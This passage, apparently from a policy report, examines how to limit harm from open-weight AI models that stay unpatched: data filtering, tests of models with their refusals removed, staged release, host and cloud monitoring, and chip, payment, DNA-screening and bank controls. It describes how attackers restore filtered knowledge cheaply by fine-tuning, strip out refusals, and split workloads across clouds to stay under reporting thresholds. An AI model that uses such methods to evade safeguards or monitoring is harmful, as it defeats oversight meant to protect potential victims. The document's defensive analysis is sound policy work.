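These cases depend on financial law, so they are only a rough guide to AI. *Van Loon* offers little protection to a network whose maintainers hold upgrade keys, because the ruling relied on nobody having control. Giving up control of one part of a system also doesn't protect people who keep running another part. A foundation that had handed its model to independent nodes but still sold access through its own gateway would be in a position much like Storm's with his website.

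The rulings also give designers conflicting incentives. After *Van Loon*, a team might destroy its emergency switch so that no government could order it to act, and users would lose the fastest way to get a patch. The Dutch judgment makes that plan risky, because a court might hold the team responsible for choosing to have no switch. Someone who builds a version of Long's unextractable model with no way to stop it would be a natural test case.

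### Node owners and private users

A miner who runs a model for money is using it professionally and could count as a deployer under the AI Act. Most of a deployer's duties, such as suspending use when a system presents a risk, apply only to high-risk systems and haven't taken effect yet. A national authority would also have to find the miner, who may appear on the network only as a cryptographic key and live outside the EU. Once found, the miner could easily comply by loading different weights, but such orders are unattractive because the authority would have to find hundreds of miners.

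Private users are mostly beyond these rules. The AI Act doesn't cover personal use, and its new ban covers deployers only if they intend to make the forbidden images. Ordinary criminal law still punishes people who write ransomware or publish fake nudes, whatever model they used, but it doesn't require anyone to update a model file.

Governments have occasionally changed software on private machines. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete, without first asking the owners, malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. It didn't patch the flaw that had let the hackers in. The FBI could reach those servers over the internet and knew where the programs were stored. It couldn't reach a disconnected laptop that way or know where the model's weights were stored on it, and the laptop's owner, unlike the owners of the hacked servers, wants to keep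 the file.

### Whether to restrict open weights

Because orders work so poorly after publication, some people want to restrict publication itself. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with full weights available only when developers have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. In the United States, the push for restrictions has had more to do with China. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American models through distillation. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes talk of sanctions and of liability for companies that host Chinese models. It also describes a letter opposing broad restrictions from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others.

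Opponents say a ban on American open weights would mainly help Chinese developers. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a leading model and will build on whatever is freely available. This is a good argument against a ban by one country but a weaker one against an agreement that included China, which nobody seems close to reaching.

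It is less settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. A US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. That reasoning may not extend to weights, which people don't read for ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Including them would make the rules more likely to survive a lawsuit.

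Supporters of open weights can also cite a recent case in which an open-weight model helped the victim of an attack. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion after finding that the leading commercial models wouldn't do the job. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the model helped contain the attack while Washington was considering limits on open weights. The attackers were agents running OpenAI's closed models, so a ban on open weights wouldn't have prevented the intrusion and might have deprived the defenders of a tool they needed.

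Criminals can download GLM-5.2 too, so one incident can't show that defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do. A commercial developer could also give trusted security teams a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a company has to be approved before an attack begins, and the Commerce Department had shown a month earlier that it could cut off that access overnight. The incident supports letting defenders keep a capable model on their own machines more than it supports letting everyone download every model.

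Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. This middle position fits the evidence better than either side's. Such a rule would have to apply mainly before release, when the developer can still test the model and withhold it.

Restrictions on hosting would be particularly bad for patching. If American companies could no longer serve a Chinese model, some of their customers would switch to another model, and others would download the weights or find a host abroad. Those who kept using the model would have left a company that could update it for all its customers and that an American court could order to do so.

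## Limiting harm from copies that stay unfixed

Some holders of a flawed model will never install a patch, and court orders won't reach most of them. Other people can still limit the damage without the holders' agreement. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights before anyone downloads them, and a hospital can close the gap in its network that an attacker would use. These measures require other people to spend money or time, or to give up privacy.

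### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If a model never learned a dangerous subject, removing its refusals won't reveal any knowledge of it. Developers can try to prevent that learning by filtering documents on the subject out of the training data before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with or without documents related to biological weapons.

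The full filter has two stages. The first flags any training document that contains at least two key terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents pass this stage. A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to delete, so a school text that mentions pathogens can stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

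One filtered model was trained without any flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Another model's data went through the same strict filter in that phase, but the classifier cleared some flagged documents for use in the final phase. Both did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. On questions about biology related to weapons, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. These questions cover fairly harmless background knowledge, so the test doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

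The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could therefore use papers it had never seen in training. Circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the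 text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, a person can too, so the model adds little. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can read fifty papers and explain to a beginner how they fit together.

Filtering also suits only some flaws. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse. It also suits hacking poorly, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming.

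### How cheaply someone can put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, but running them isn't expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could run one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models for about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

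Leaving data out of a model's training is no defence if that data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations, without proteins from viruses. Fine-tuning the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, on the missing proteins cost $47 to $79 and restored its performance. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not need to create or buy the data.

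A model can also infer filtered information from related data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal activity still carried information about how deadly different influenza viruses are. The researchers extracted this information with a simple statistical model fitted to 37 examples, without changing Evo 2.

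Newer ways of filtering training data make it harder for a model to learn a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual words and phrases from the model during training instead of deleting whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, ended up about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of only about 30. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had expected a model to need knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

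Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also added, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about one billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered one, 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The gap grew with the size of the model. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

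Among users, biologists and doctors lose the most from filtering training data, because a filter can't cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from related, harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford's model lost some ordinary biology along with the medicine. The developer pays for the filtering and has to decide on it before an expensive training run, and reversing that decision later is expensive too. A partial filter may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

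### Testing a model with its refusals removed

A developer can also find out before release what the model would do if an attacker used it. Tests of the unmodified model don't show this, because anyone who downloads the model can change it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute, names data curation and audits with full access to the weights as two of the most important safeguards. Full access lets auditors fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

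Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this before the company released the weights of gpt-oss. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to do as well as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking competitions. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 overall, and o3 was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well.

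Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used similar reasoning for its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests were no more dangerous than open models people could already download.

The weak point in both decisions is the comparison with what is already available. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the best open one, each can fairly call its own contribution small, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the one they started from. Developers also need to set an absolute limit in advance, above which they won't release the weights whatever their competitors have done.

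Testing also doesn't limit harm unless someone acts on the results. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American governments' testing institutes examined the model's hacking skills in between. TechInformed reports that, once inside a simulated company network, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes found that its safeguards failed to block offensive operations, according to Park (2026) in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, but Moonshot still published the weights.

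The developer pays for these tests, and everyone else waits for the model while they run. A large company can afford a million-dollar test more easily than a university can. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, proposes a more modest requirement, that models be tested for resistance to abliteration before any open release. According to the article, people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model, so the useful result would be what the model can do without them.

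### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access step by step and to stop if the evidence is bad. A small group would first use the model on the company's servers, then the public would, under monitoring, and only then might the company publish the weights. A middle stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train their own version without holding the weights, so the company can still monitor their use and cut them off. The reasoning is sound, though Thinking Machines sells such a service and so has a commercial reason to favor this stage.

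The delay gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. They already get some warning from closed models of what open ones will soon be able to do. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted UK AISI's finding that two leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The July figure comes from short tests of particular skills, and the gap was somewhat longer for attacks with many steps.

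Staged release is hardest on people who need the weights. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server has to wait, and so does an unvetted independent researcher. The wait may also achieve nothing, because a rival can publish an equally capable model in the meantime. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage.

None of this helps with weights that are already public. UK AISI suggests that developers can at least make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement, but people who want the harmful answers won't switch to it, just as they wouldn't install a patch.

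### How much hardware a large model needs

Once the weights are out, the next obstacle is having a machine that can run them. The weights have to fit in memory, and the amount depends on how precisely the machine stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The table compares it with the two sizes of gpt-oss, using the rounded weight counts in their names. An H100 data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a good home graphics card has about 24.

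| Model | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100s needed at 4 bits | 24 GB home cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 GB | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 GB | 60 GB | 1 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 | 59 |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the conversation. Someone with a single consumer graphics card could run Kimi K3 by loading its weights from disk piece by piece, but it would answer very slowly.

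Few people own 18 H100s, but a criminal gang and many individuals could afford to rent them. At $4 per chip per hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, they cost $72 an hour. The need for hardware therefore doesn't stop a serious attacker from using a very large model, but the attacker usually has to rent from a company, which can ask who is renting the machines and why.

The obstacle also shrinks with time. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls about threefold each year. Some of that progress produces smaller models with the same ability, so a model that needs a rented cluster today may have an equivalent that runs on a home graphics card in a few years.

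### Checks by hosts and cloud companies

Ansari's September 2026 survey of 20 ways to govern AI in use is the most systematic guide to what these companies can do. It covers monitoring, such as tracing requests to an account, and enforcement, such as limiting the number of requests or suspending a customer. Ansari also rated each measure against different kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Measures rated adequate, out of 20 |
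|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
| A user with the resources of a state | 3 |
| A state that runs the model in its own data centre | 0 |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently checked the readiness ratings for seven of the measures and agreed with five. The overall pattern is still plausible because nearly all of these measures depend on a company that wants to enforce them.

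A commercial host is in the best position to limit harm from unfixed copies. It can cut off abusive customers, require proof of identity, and limit the number of requests, which slows down anyone who wants to attack thousands of targets. Anthropic's lowest paid tier, for example, allows 50 requests a minute, while its highest standard tier allows 4,000. These checks run outside the model, so they still work if someone removes the model's refusals.

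Criminals can get around them by using somebody else's account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller's many customers can look like one busy business to a host.

A cloud company that only rents out machines can see who pays, how many chips they use and how much data goes in and out, but usually not the prompts. It could report customers who run models on a very large scale. But if the rule covered anyone who rents 100 or more H100s, an attacker could run five copies of Kimi K3 at one company and five at another without triggering a report, because five copies at 4 bits need only 90 H100s. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could split a training run between clouds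 in the same way, and that companies would have to share information to notice. Splitting inference is even easier, because the copies don't need to communicate.

These measures reduce the privacy of honest customers. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and points out that the law on it is much less developed than the technology. A patient asking about an embarrassing illness and a journalist working on a leak both have good reasons to avoid a host that keeps records. If they move to a private copy, the host can no longer monitor them or any abuser who does the same. Checking customers once, when they open an account or ask for an unusually large number of machines, does less harm than reading everything they write.

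### Controls on chips and payments

Governments can also restrict the chips, and export controls already limit who can buy the most powerful ones. Kryś and colleagues suggest that these controls might give more weight to memory speed and to the equipment that connects chips within a machine. A more ambitious idea is to build chips that can prove where they are or that stop working without a renewed digital licence.

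These controls work best on new data-centre chips, which few companies make. They don't affect the cards already in people's homes, and extending them to home cards would burden millions of gamers and students to reach a handful of abusers. A remote off switch would also be a tempting target, because anyone who stole the licence keys, or a government that wanted to punish another country, could use it to disable hospitals' chips as well as criminals'.

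Payment controls affect anyone who sells access to an unfixed model. Card companies can refuse to serve a host, and cryptocurrency exchanges can refuse to trade a network's token. Miners pay for electricity in ordinary money, so these refusals can work without any change to the network's software. A miner that spends 90% of its income on running costs loses money once exchanging its tokens costs more than 10% of their value.

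The same restriction affects miners who serve harmless requests and everyone who holds the token. It may only move the activity elsewhere, as when pressure from payment processors pushed Civitai's banned models onto Hugging Face. Token holders can trade directly with one another or use an exchange in another country. The restriction doesn't affect volunteers who run a model for free.

The next table shows what each control can do in four places where a copy might run.

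| Control | Commercial host's data centre | Rented cluster | Distributed network | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The host can identify users and close accounts | The cloud company knows who rents the machines, but not who sends the requests | Possible at a gateway, if the network has one | Nobody is there to check |
| Monitoring | The host can scan requests | The cloud company sees the amount of computing and traffic | Each node sees only its own part of the work | None |
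| Chip controls | Strong for new chips | Strong for new chips, through the cloud company | Weak if members use home cards | Weak |
| Payment controls | Strong | Strong, except against stolen cards and accounts | They reduce miners' income but don't affect volunteers | None, because the owner pays nobody |

All four controls are weak or useless against a model running on a home computer. Ansari notes that a model on a private machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring, so only the hardware is left to regulate. For models small enough to run there, protection has to come before release or at the target.

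### Repairing the software that attackers aim at

Protecting the target works whichever copy of a model the attacker uses, and the NCSC's findings suggest it works well. The agency saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026, but said none of them exploited new weaknesses. AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

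NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. The attacks it describes succeeded where organisations had neglected the basics. This is good evidence for spending money on ordinary defences, but the victims had been told to do that for years.

AI is also helping the people who write the fixes. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Users still have to install these fixes, which can take a long time, as it has for the owners of old PHP servers.

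The reassuring finding from November may not last. On 1 December NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in leading models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Models that can discover new weaknesses will break into some organisations that have installed every available patch.

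The agency advises connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. Connecting fewer systems helps even against unknown flaws, because an attacker can't easily reach a machine that isn't exposed. Patching within hours leaves little time to test an update or discover that it is malicious, as the LiteLLM versions were. A large bank can test a patch overnight, but a village clinic may have only one part-time technician to do it.

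The main objection to relying on targets to defend themselves is that the clinic pays for protection against a model that somebody else published and a third person misused. Governments could shift part of the cost by funding repairs to widely used software or by making its suppliers provide updates for longer, though the clinic would still have to install them.

### Screening DNA orders and bank transfers

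Biological attacks require physical materials, which gives defenders a chance to stop them that they don't have with cyberattacks. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever model the attacker used, including one whose owner has restored its filtered knowledge, and it also works if the instructions came from a textbook.

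Screening software needs updates too. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. That patch was much easier to distribute than one for an open-weight model, because it only had to reach a small number of companies, and they wanted it.

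The companies pay for screening, and researchers with legitimate orders sometimes face delays and extra questions. The biggest gap is that some companies don't screen. A customer refused by one company can try another, split an order among several, or buy a desktop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. A law requiring all suppliers to screen would close part of this gap and keep companies that already screen from losing business to those that don't.

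Fraud has a similar bottleneck, because a criminal who uses a model to imitate a daughter's voice or write a convincing invoice still needs the victim to send money through a bank. Banks can check that the name on the account matches the intended recipient, delay an unusual transfer and call the customer on a known number. In Britain they have a financial reason to do so, because since October 2024 they have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost.

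Payment delays inconvenience customers, and the inconvenience can be serious if a delay holds up the purchase of a house. Criminals adapt by coaching victims to lie to the bank, or by asking for cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall. Delays still help because many scams depend on hurrying the victim.

Fake intimate images have no comparable bottleneck. The person depicted can't prevent a stranger from making one at home, and a platform can only limit how far it spreads.
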